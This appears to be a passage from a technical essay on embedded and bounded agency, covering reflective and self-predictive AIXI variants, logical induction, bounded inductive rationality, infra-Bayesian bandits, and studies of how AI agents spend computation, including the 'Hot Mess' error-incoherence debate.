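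Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a long stretch as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1, for any margin ε. The players don't have to know at the start that they have opponents. But *Attacking the grain of truth problem* points out that Thompson sampling necessarily sacrifices many of these stretches before it converges. Like Lattimore's exploring agent, an agent that uses it may also walk into a trap and then behave optimally there.

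### Computable in the limit

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a method that approximates one with an ordinary computer:

1. Make a list of all possible questions.
2. At stage k, assign each of the first k questions a probability of the answer 1, using only multiples of 2^−k.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, and check whether their behaviour contradicts the assigned answers.
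4. If it doesn't, go on to stage k + 1 and refine the answers. If every refinement leads to a contradiction, go back and change an earlier choice.

Each stage has only finitely many choices, so the search can return to it only finitely many times. The answer to each question therefore eventually stops changing, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

Reflective AIXI is thus computable in the limit. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ordinary AIXI is not, although a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is. Adding the oracle makes AIXI easier to compute, partly because the agent can leave ties to the oracle instead of having to determine whether two actions are exactly tied. Wyeth and Hutter consider computability in the limit the main attraction of reflective AIXI, because it means that some program can be stopped at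 any time to give a provisional decision, and that these decisions eventually become as good as the ideal agent's.

"Eventually" may be a very long time. At stage 10 the search covers only ten questions and runs each program for ten steps, but there are already 1,025^10 possible sets of answers, or about 10^30. The theorem doesn't limit how long provisional decisions can stay bad, so we can't use it to judge which of two real programs is closer to the ideal after an hour.

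### Sink or swim

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still plans as if it will choose the best action at every future step. The robot at the nuclear disaster site needed to predict its own later actions instead. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed an agent that does this, but their motivation came from game-playing programs such as MuZero. These programs plan several moves ahead, then train a neural network to predict the moves that the planning will recommend, so they don't have to repeat all the work. Catt and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if an ideal agent relied entirely on such predictions.

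Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. After a history h, it takes the action

a* = argmax_a Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. There is only one maximisation, over the current action. By the agent's own estimate, its choice is at least as good as what it would have predicted of itself. The self-model then learns from that choice, so its predictions should improve over time. Catt and colleagues compared rough approximations of the two agents in five environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

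Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, under two assumptions. The first is that its actual policy is among those it considers. They left finding a suitable set of policies to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues later showed that reflective oracles provide one. The second is that the policy is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that the agent would not fall much further short of the best possible result after an action it avoids than after one it takes. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that a condition of this kind holds for any combination of policies and environments.

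Wyeth explains the difficulty with an example called "sink or swim", which he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.8 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI assumes it will act sensibly in the water, so it jumps in and swims. Self-AIXI instead uses its self-model to predict what it would do in the water. If it has never been in the water and its self-model gives swimming a probability of 0.5, it values jumping at only 0.5 and stays on the island. If it did jump, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

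AIXI's confidence is harmful if the agent might really lose control. Suppose the water is so cold that the agent's muscles have a 30% chance of seizing up. Jumping is then worth 0.7, and the agent should stay on the island. An agent whose self-model includes this risk will stay, but one that plans like AIXI will jump. No fixed level of self-trust suits both kinds of water. An agent needs evidence about how it behaves in the water, and jumping in may be the only way to get it.

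### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025 Wyeth proposed self-reflective AIXI, which combines a reflective oracle with Self-AIXI's planning method. Like joint AIXI, it predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses may not include the process that chooses its actions, but self-reflective AIXI's always do, because its choices are computable with the oracle.

It can therefore learn that something in the environment sometimes changes its actions. If a faulty motor occasionally replaces the intended action with a random one, the agent learns to expect this and takes the best action it can. But it doesn't correct for a systematic fault. If the motor always swaps left and right and the agent wants to go left, it selects left and goes right. Hardened AIXI would learn to select right. Wyeth accepts his agent's failure to correct for the fault because he thinks a decision theory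 should tell an agent which action to want, assuming it is in control.

He also compared the single set of beliefs in self-reflective AIXI with the separate beliefs about self and environment in Self-AIXI. With a reflective oracle, the probabilities that the two agents assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with a dualistic view of itself as separate from the world can thus learn that it is part of the world, and an agent that starts with an embedded view can learn that a boundary exists between itself and the world.

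Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that an agent's results will be close to the best possible if the environment is deterministic and the agent is nearly certain that it will keep choosing actions by its own rule. But Wyeth has added a notice to the post, still there in May 2026, calling the theorem "currently broken". The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but he suggests that a special kind of reflective oracle, called a cooperative oracle, might repair it.

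Sink or swim illustrates the gap. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it follows its own rule, and the rule tells it to stay on the island. When it considers what would happen if it jumped, it reasons that an agent following the rule would not jump. Jumping would therefore be evidence for the remaining 0.1%, in which something has gone wrong and the agent may well sink. So it stays, as it predicted. Its trust in itself is almost complete and correct, but it gets 0.8 when it could have had 1.

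Like joint AIXI, self-reflective AIXI avoids Emmy's division by zero because it gives every action some positive probability. But as an action's probability shrinks, the agent's view of that action depends more and more on hypotheses the agent considers very unlikely. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its future choices.

### Agents that meet copies of themselves

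*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies self-prediction to agents that resemble one another. An agent that predicts its own actions together with the rest of the world can treat those actions as evidence of what similar agents will do. The agents may be similar because they are copies of the same AI model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

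Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist treats the other agent's choice as fixed and defects because that gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. An evidential decision theorist asks what each of its own actions would indicate. If the other agent is an exact copy in the same situation, cooperating indicates a payoff of 3 and defecting a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates. If the other agent is an inexact copy that makes the same choice with probability s, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 5(1 − s) + s for defecting, so the agent should cooperate whenever s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

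Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which every agent responds as well as possible given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds as well as possible given its own beliefs about itself and the others. They prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and they use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. This result is weaker than convergence to an embedded equilibrium, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong.

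They also argue that an agent doesn't need a special assumption to expect others like itself. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Adding a second copy to the description of a universe takes only a few extra bits, while adding a particular unrelated agent of the same size takes about 1,000. A prior that favours simplicity therefore gives a copy far more weight than any one unrelated agent of that size. This doesn't make a copy likely overall, because there are so many possible unrelated opponents, but the agent takes the possibility seriously before it has any evidence.

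The agents in *Reflective Oracles* evaluate their actions causally, so they would defect against their own copies. A defector facing a cooperator gets 5, the highest payoff in the table, but two copies of the defector get only 1 each. An oracle lets agents form consistent predictions of one another but doesn't determine how they should use those predictions, so theorists who agree about the oracle can still disagree about which of two agents is better.

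### The price of a question

Reflective oracles let an agent like AIXI consider worlds that contain itself, which AIXI could not do. Agents that use them can reason about equally powerful agents without an infinite regress, and those that also predict their own actions can learn that the world interferes with those actions. These abilities depend on the oracle answering any question instantly, without using energy or producing heat.

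An agent with such an oracle has no reason to stop thinking early. In the Heating Up game, it could reverse the hash instantly and so would know how to open the box. Wyeth also points out that an agent with AIXI's computing power would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, which help real agents a great deal. He tried to design an unlimited agent that sends a few bits of advice to a limited one, but concluded that so much computing power left little of interest to study. He no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation.

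This approach also does not account for self-improvement. A Gödel machine can gain from faster code, but an agent that can already find the best action cannot. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as reflective AIXI's main limitation and say it is unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledged in 2015 that the real world contains no reflective oracles. A real agent that predicts another will often have to act before it finishes the necessary calculation, so it needs a way to be uncertain about mathematical facts that it could in principle work out.

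## Standards that ask only that an agent not be beaten cheaply

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody has calculated the 10^100th digit of π, and a sensible person would assign probability 1/2 to its being odd. But the digit follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, and in probability theory a consequence is always at least as probable as whatever implies it. If the digit is odd, anyone certain of both must be certain that it is odd. A reasoner that obeys the theory therefore has to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

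A well-known argument for obeying probability theory is that anyone who violates it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who had calculated the digit could win money from anybody who offered even odds on it. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells wanted a weaker requirement that a real reasoner could meet. One way to weaken it is to limit the bookmaker too, and require only that no reasonably fast program can keep winning money from the reasoner.

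### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) made this idea precise by treating beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. Every day the reasoner sets new prices and has to buy or sell shares at them. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes more and more theorems.

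The traders are programs that see the prices so far and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning that the time a trader takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way the statements could still turn out, given the theorems published by that day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

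Suppose that on day n the market sells shares in the claim that digit number 2^n of π is odd, and that it always charges 60 cents. As far as anybody knows, finding that digit takes about 2^n steps, which is too many for an efficient trader. But the trader can still sell shares for 60 cents each and pay out $1 about half the time, so it gains 10 cents a share on average. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, it can limit its risk and still gain without limit in the long run. A logical inductor therefore can't keep charging 60 cents. Its price has to approach 50 cents, provided the digits have no pattern that a trader could find with the help of past prices.

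A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If a published theorem establishes that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

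1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, and scales down any order that could make a trader lose more than its budget.
2. It adds the orders together, with less weight for traders further down the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, this combined trader could too.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

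The permitted gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth of a dollar and so on, so the combined trader never gains more than a dollar in total, and no trader on the list can exploit the market.

Step 3 is circular, because the orders depend on the prices and the prices on the orders. Some statements are about their own price, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, a share is worth $1 and every trader should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is worthless and every trader should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by randomising.

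The algorithm finds the prices by trying one list of them after another. Ten statements priced in whole cents allow about 10^20 lists, and the real search may need many more statements and much finer prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but give no formula for it, since it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. Wyeth remarks that the leading proposals for assigning probabilities to unfinished computations beat all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time.

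### What the market learns, and when

In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability. The price of every provable statement approaches $1, the price of every refutable one approaches $0, and the price of any statement that the axioms don't settle approaches a value strictly in between.

The prices can also become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves it for that input, but may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor still learns to be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones. A logical inductor similarly learns to predict its own prices,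 and usually to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

No program can calculate in general how long this learning will take. Such a program would give a deadline for each statement and each level below $1, after which the statement's price must stay above that level if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement doesn't approach $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, but it is known that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic.

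*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation it will need. The criterion also can't rank real reasoners, because a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. A market could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for a trillion days and still meet the standard. Logical induction also includes no method for selecting which questions to work on, so an agent that urgently needs one answer can't direct the market's computation toward it.

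### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, which lies between 0 and 1. Its rivals are hypotheses, programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

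- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent must choose between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 2^t-th digit of π is odd and 0 if it is even. As in Savage's example, ordinary decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit, which the agent can't do in time.

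One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Following it never earns less than that, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. From some round onward, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6, and since it can't keep overestimating, its average reward must also reach 0.6. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the bet pays 0.5 on average. An agent that bet in a tenth of the rounds would average only 0.59, so the share of rounds in which the agent bets must shrink to zero.

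Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.7, which is more than 0.6, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each test falls short by 0.2 on average, so the total shortfall after 100 tests is about 20. The tests never stop, but they can become so rare that they have no effect on the long-run average. If the sure payment were only 0.4, the bet would on average pay what was promised by hypotheses that recommend it and promise slightly less than 0.5, and the agent would have to learn to bet.

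The standard would require more if a hypothesis could calculate the digits. Such a hypothesis would recommend the bet and promise 1 when the digit is odd, and otherwise recommend the sure payment and promise 0.6. Since following it would always yield the promised reward, the agent would have to average at least 0.8. Whether an average of 0.6 meets the standard therefore depends on how much computing time the theorist allows the hypotheses.

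An agent can't use the theory to decide a single bet on digit number 10^100. The theory requires the agent to learn good odds over many such bets, but not to know those odds from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say there can't be a theory of how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

### An auction among hypotheses

To show that a program can meet their standard, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that runs an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent adopts the highest bid as its estimate and follows the winner's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which eventually lets it bid enough to be tested again.

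In one version, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(t·i²) in round t. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 over the first million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 a round. But hypothesis number 1,000 receives only a millionth as much as the first. Even if it saved its entire allowance, it would need about 10^260,000 rounds before it could outbid a hypothesis that promises 0.6. Dividing the allowance by the square root of t instead of t would shorten the wait to about 90 billion rounds, but would raise the limit on the overestimate in the first million rounds from 24 to about 3,300. A designer can also shorten the wait by putting good hypotheses near the top of the list, but only if the designer knows which ones are good.

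The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the rivals it has to beat. It runs more hypotheses over time, but the designer can add them as slowly as desired. If each hypothesis may use on the order of t² steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of t² steps times a factor that grows without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. So not all standards of this kind require the enormous computing time that the logical induction algorithm uses.

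However, the agent can meet this standard only against rivals that use less time than it does. If it used no more time than its rivals, one of them could work out the agent's next choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test that rival and would fail the standard. Asymptotic bounded optimality also gives an agent extra speed, but only by a constant factor.

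### Worlds that predict the agent

The theory can handle some worlds that contain a copy of the agent. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A deterministic agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the other option. But the bounded agent learns only from the rewards it receives. It gets 0 whenever it chooses B, and a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to choose A nearly every time.

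Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the present round. With payoffs of 3 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, each agent can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. But the theory also allows them to settle close to any other mixture of outcomes that gives both more than 1 on average, so it predicts very little about what they will do.

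Other features make the standard a poor fit for a robot. The agent maximises only the current round's reward, so it would drain its battery for a slightly higher reward now. Like Lattimore's exploring agent, it may also have to try actions that destroy it, because the theory assumes there will always be another round.

### Regret

Learning theorists more often judge an agent by its regret, which is a benchmark strategy's total reward minus the agent's. If regret after T rounds is about √T, the average shortfall per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

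The choice of benchmark is a problem when the world can predict the agent. In the example with options A and B, an agent that always chooses A gets 0.5 when B would have given 1, so its regret grows by 0.5 every round even though it couldn't have done better by switching. An agent with a private source of randomness can keep its average regret low, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require one.

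They also show that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. Suppose a predictor knows the probability p that the agent will choose option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always chooses option 1 gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because option 1 would also have paid 0.25.

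Many regret bounds also assume realizability, which an embedded agent can rarely count on. The usual alternative is to assume nothing about the world and compare the learner with the best strategy in a given class. When actions have lasting effects, as they do for most embedded agents, matching that strategy usually takes far too much data.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism takes another approach, in which a hypothesis describes only part of how the world behaves. Kosoy developed a version for repeated choices in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). For each option, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick a different member of the set in every round. The value of an option is its expected reward in the worst case. If V* is the highest such value under the true hypothesis, regret over T rounds is

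R = T · V* − (expected total reward)

Suppose a casino owner adjusts a slot machine every round in ways the agent can't predict, but the law requires an expected payout of at least 0.7. The agent can learn the legal minimum without a model of the owner. If the only alternative is a sure 0.6, V* is 0.7, and an agent with low regret has to average about 0.7 or more. The agent's hypotheses must still include a true one, but a true statement about the minimum payout is much easier to include than a complete description of the casino.

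But the benchmark can be too easy to meet. Suppose the true hypothesis about the bet on distant digits of π leaves each digit completely open. The bet is then worth 0 in the worst case. If the sure payment is 0.4, an agent that always takes it has no regret, although the bet would pay 0.5 on average. A boundedly rational inductive agent would have to learn to bet.

Experiments show a similar drawback of caution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian and ordinary Bayesian agents on slot-machine problems where one arm may be a trap. The infra-Bayesian agents did as well as the Bayesian agents or better when most worlds were risky, but had substantially higher regret when the worlds were relatively safe.

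Kosoy's 2024 work didn't establish that a fast program could achieve low regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives such a program for a special case, where the options and outcomes each form a ball and linear equations connect each option with its possible average outcomes. The program keeps a region of plausible outcomes. It picks the option with the best worst case, giving less weight to outcomes far outside the region, and repeats that option while tracking the average result. Once there is enough evidence that this average lies outside the region, the program enlarges the region and picks again. Over T rounds, it does this only about log T times, and its regret grows roughly as √T.

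Small changes to the problem make it much harder. If the possible outcomes form a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In another example, finding the best option is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

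### The choice of rivals

These standards judge an agent by which rivals can beat it rather than by whether it is the best, so a lot depends on the choice of rivals. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders mainly for mathematical convenience. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and states a theorem that makes it matter less in the limit. On certain widely spaced days, even traders that take exponential time can't exploit a logical inductor's prices, because those days are so late that a polynomial amount of time has become enormous.

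This is little help to an agent with a finite life. A stronger guarantee that takes effect a trillion years later doesn't change what the agent does now. The order in which the program lists its rivals matters more, and the theorist is as free to choose that order as to choose AIXI's reference machine.

Kosoy and Pathak point out a related weakness of asymptotic guarantees. If a standard requires only that average regret tend to zero, a very slow learner can pass as a fast one by postponing its work. A calculation that takes 2^50 steps counts as fast if the learner waits until round 2^50 to do it, but by then the learner has acted badly for about a quadrillion rounds. They therefore require regret over T rounds to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, multiplied by a factor at most polynomial in the size of the problem. This bound applies after any number of rounds, so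 it can limit the regret of an agent with a finite life.

### An AI that could improve on the theory

Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he looks into it, because it aims at algorithms with provably good properties. But he doubts that theorists can show such an algorithm is a good model of a superintelligent AI, which "could have tinkered further than you". He makes an exception for theorists who only want to model an AI they built themselves, though they would have to develop the theory far enough to serve as a blueprint.

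Kosoy and Pathak's own work is a small example of this. They proved, mostly by themselves, that a fast learner could keep its regret over T rounds to about T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, then used their notes to improve this to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. A theorist who had used the first algorithm to model a capable AI would have underestimated what the AI could do.

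But this line of work offers a partial reply to Wyeth. Kosoy and Pathak show that in the worst case of their problem, every learner's regret is at least a constant times √T. This limit applies even to a superintelligent AI, whatever algorithm it invents. The AI could still improve the constants, do better in easier cases, or find an advantage that the model leaves out.

Bounded inductive rationality suggests a different reply because it doesn't commit the theorist to any particular method. If a more capable AI discovers an efficient method that earns more, and the method can avoid overestimating its earnings, then it was already among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent must eventually do about as well. But if the method is hypothesis number 1,000 in the auction, the agent might not try it for 10^260,000 rounds, while the AI that discovered it can use it immediately.

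## How well present AI agents spend their computation

Bounded optimality compares a program with every other program its machine could run. AI agents seem well suited to this comparison, because engineers can record each step an agent takes and how much computation it uses. Most present agents run a large language model in a loop. The model reads the task, writes text, and may call a tool, such as a program that searches files or runs tests. The loop adds the tool's output to the text and runs the model again, until the model marks the task as finished.

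An AI agent built on a language model can use more computation by reasoning at greater length before it answers, calling more tools, reading more files, or attempting the same task several times and combining the results. Many providers let customers set a reasoning budget or an effort level. Engineers usually count the computation in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

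In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) consider it a failure when an agent runs its full procedure on a simple question. They propose testing whether agents adjust their computation to the task's difficulty. They cite MIRROR, a study of sixteen models, as evidence that a model may have information about its own reliability and still not use it to choose what to do.

### Cost against a known minimum

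Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, begin with a trivial job. A home page has two email links with different icons, and the instruction is to give the second link the first one's icon. An agent may reread the icon library, the site's directories and its dependencies before it changes two lines. Yin and Feng measure this kind of waste by comparing the agent's cost with the lowest cost that would have been enough:

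waste = (C_actual − C_min) / C_min

An agent with a waste of 4 has used five times the resources it needed. Resource use is a weighted sum of seconds, tokens, tool calls and files read in full. Only successful runs count towards the waste, because using few resources on a failed run saves nothing.

Yin and Feng know the minimum because they built the tasks, 121 edits in simulated code repositories. Some edits involve a single file. The hardest also require a change in a file that a text search won't find, because it refers to the same code by another name. No language model takes part. Yin and Feng compared four procedures that they had written by hand:

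| Procedure | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file, then edit | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Search, edit and test | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 |
| Search, read what turns up, follow links to other files | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| Estimate, then expand | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Known minimum | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

The fourth procedure estimates from the instruction how much of the repository is relevant, makes the smallest edit that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. Its lead doesn't depend much on how Yin and Feng weighted the different resources. They tried 4,000 random sets of weights, and under 99.8% of them it had the lowest weighted resource use of the procedures that solved every task. When they reworded the instructions so that its estimates became much less accurate, it still solved every task, and its resource use rose by 8.7%.

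Even the best program would probably waste some computation by this measure. The minimum comes from a procedure that is given the location of every edit, whereas an agent has to find it. In 18 of the tasks, the wording doesn't show that another file needs changing. Without its expansion step, the fourth procedure averages only 14.9 but fails all 18. A program that handles both kinds of task will therefore make some checks that turn out to be unnecessary. Russell and Subramanian made the same distinction between the best computation for one decision and the best program for all of them.

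Yin and Feng also tested a real model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It made five edits to an open-source library of ten files, three times under each of three prompts. Even when the prompt told it to read everything first, it opened fewer than four files per task on average. It used about 80,500 tokens per task when told to estimate and then expand, compared with 83,900 under an ordinary prompt and 98,600 when told to read everything. But the saving over the ordinary prompt came from a single task, and on the other four together the model used more tokens with the estimating prompt. It succeeded in all 15 runs only with the ordinary prompt, although its one failure with the estimating prompt came from the provider's limit on tokens per minute.

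The known minimum is harder to interpret here. The simplest edits need about 210 tokens of file contents, and GPT-4o used between 4,100 and 5,400. The hardest needs about 10,000, and GPT-4o used between 260,000 and 350,000. GPT-4o therefore used roughly 20 to 35 times the minimum, but this overstates the waste, because the agent's total includes the instructions and earlier text that the model reads at each step, while the minimum includes only the necessary files.

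### Agents that choose when to decide

In these tests, people wrote the procedures and prompts. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead let agents learn how much to compute. They used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) on Atari video games that run at 60 frames a second. DQN, a standard agent, looks at the screen and picks an action every five frames, or 12 times a second, a rate its designers chose. The new agent also picks whether to hold each action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames.

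The new agent loses a fixed amount of reward for each decision it makes. Orenstein and colleagues set this penalty equal to a fully trained standard agent's average reward per decision. The standard agent's net reward is therefore zero, while an agent that earned the same reward with a third of the decisions would keep two thirds of it.

The new agent averaged 3.6 decisions a second and scored higher than the standard agent in 75% of 46 games. Its results ranged from a 30% loss in score to a 487% improvement. It learned to decide at different rates in different games. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so the new agent, which decided less often, saw about three times as much play. That might explain its higher scores, but Orenstein and colleagues doubt it, because the games with the largest savings were not generally those with the largest improvements. Retraining the standard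 agent at a lower fixed rate also brought little gain.

The agent controls only how often its neural network runs. Each run uses the same amount of computation, so the agent can't think longer about a difficult moment. The experimenters also choose the penalty for each run, which raises the same difficulty as the penalty for effort in resource-rational models of people. Orenstein and colleagues describe a case without this problem, a computer that turns a solar panel towards the sun. The panel's output and the computer's consumption are both amounts of energy, as in the toy car, so nobody has to decide how to convert one into the other.

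In the games where the new agent scored higher, the experiment proves that the standard agent wasn't running the best program for its hardware. It doesn't measure how far either agent is from that program. A language model with 32 billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, is one of 2^(512 billion) models that would fit in the same memory, and training examines very few of them. Each improvement shows that the previous program fell short of the best by at least the size of the improvement, but nobody has an upper limit on the shortfall. Even for the Fourier transform, which has an exact definition, nobody proved a matching lower limit on the computation needed for sixty years, and the one that OpenAI proved in 2026 covers only linear circuits. Nobody has a comparable limit for fixing software or answering questions.

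### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

More reasoning often improves a model's answers, but Yin and Feng cite work on "overthinking" in which extra reasoning wasted tokens or made answers worse. They also cite Ares, a system that chooses an effort level for each step an agent takes. Its developers report up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens at a similar success rate.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide evidence on what longer reasoning and repeated attempts achieve. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

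error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Averaging E independent attempts divides an agent's variance by E and leaves its bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, the error is 0.4 with one attempt, 0.2 with three, and 0.11 with thirty. The first two extra attempts remove more error than the next 27, and no number of attempts can bring the error below 0.1. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's o4-mini when they collected 320 answers to each of a set of difficult science questions. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't return to its starting point and act again.

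Hägele and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on coding and on questions about science and safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but less consistent.

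A model might still do worse if it stopped early, because it may reason for longer on the attempts where it has run into trouble. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the inconsistency. A long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one, so the effect may come from the questions rather than the models.

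Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that failures of capable AI will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

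The arithmetic for coding tasks supports him. Hägele and colleagues score each software test as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 90% on that test, and one that never passes has an incoherence of zero. With several tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always passes one test and always fails another has an incoherence of zero. One that passes each test half of the time has the same average score but an incoherence of 50%.

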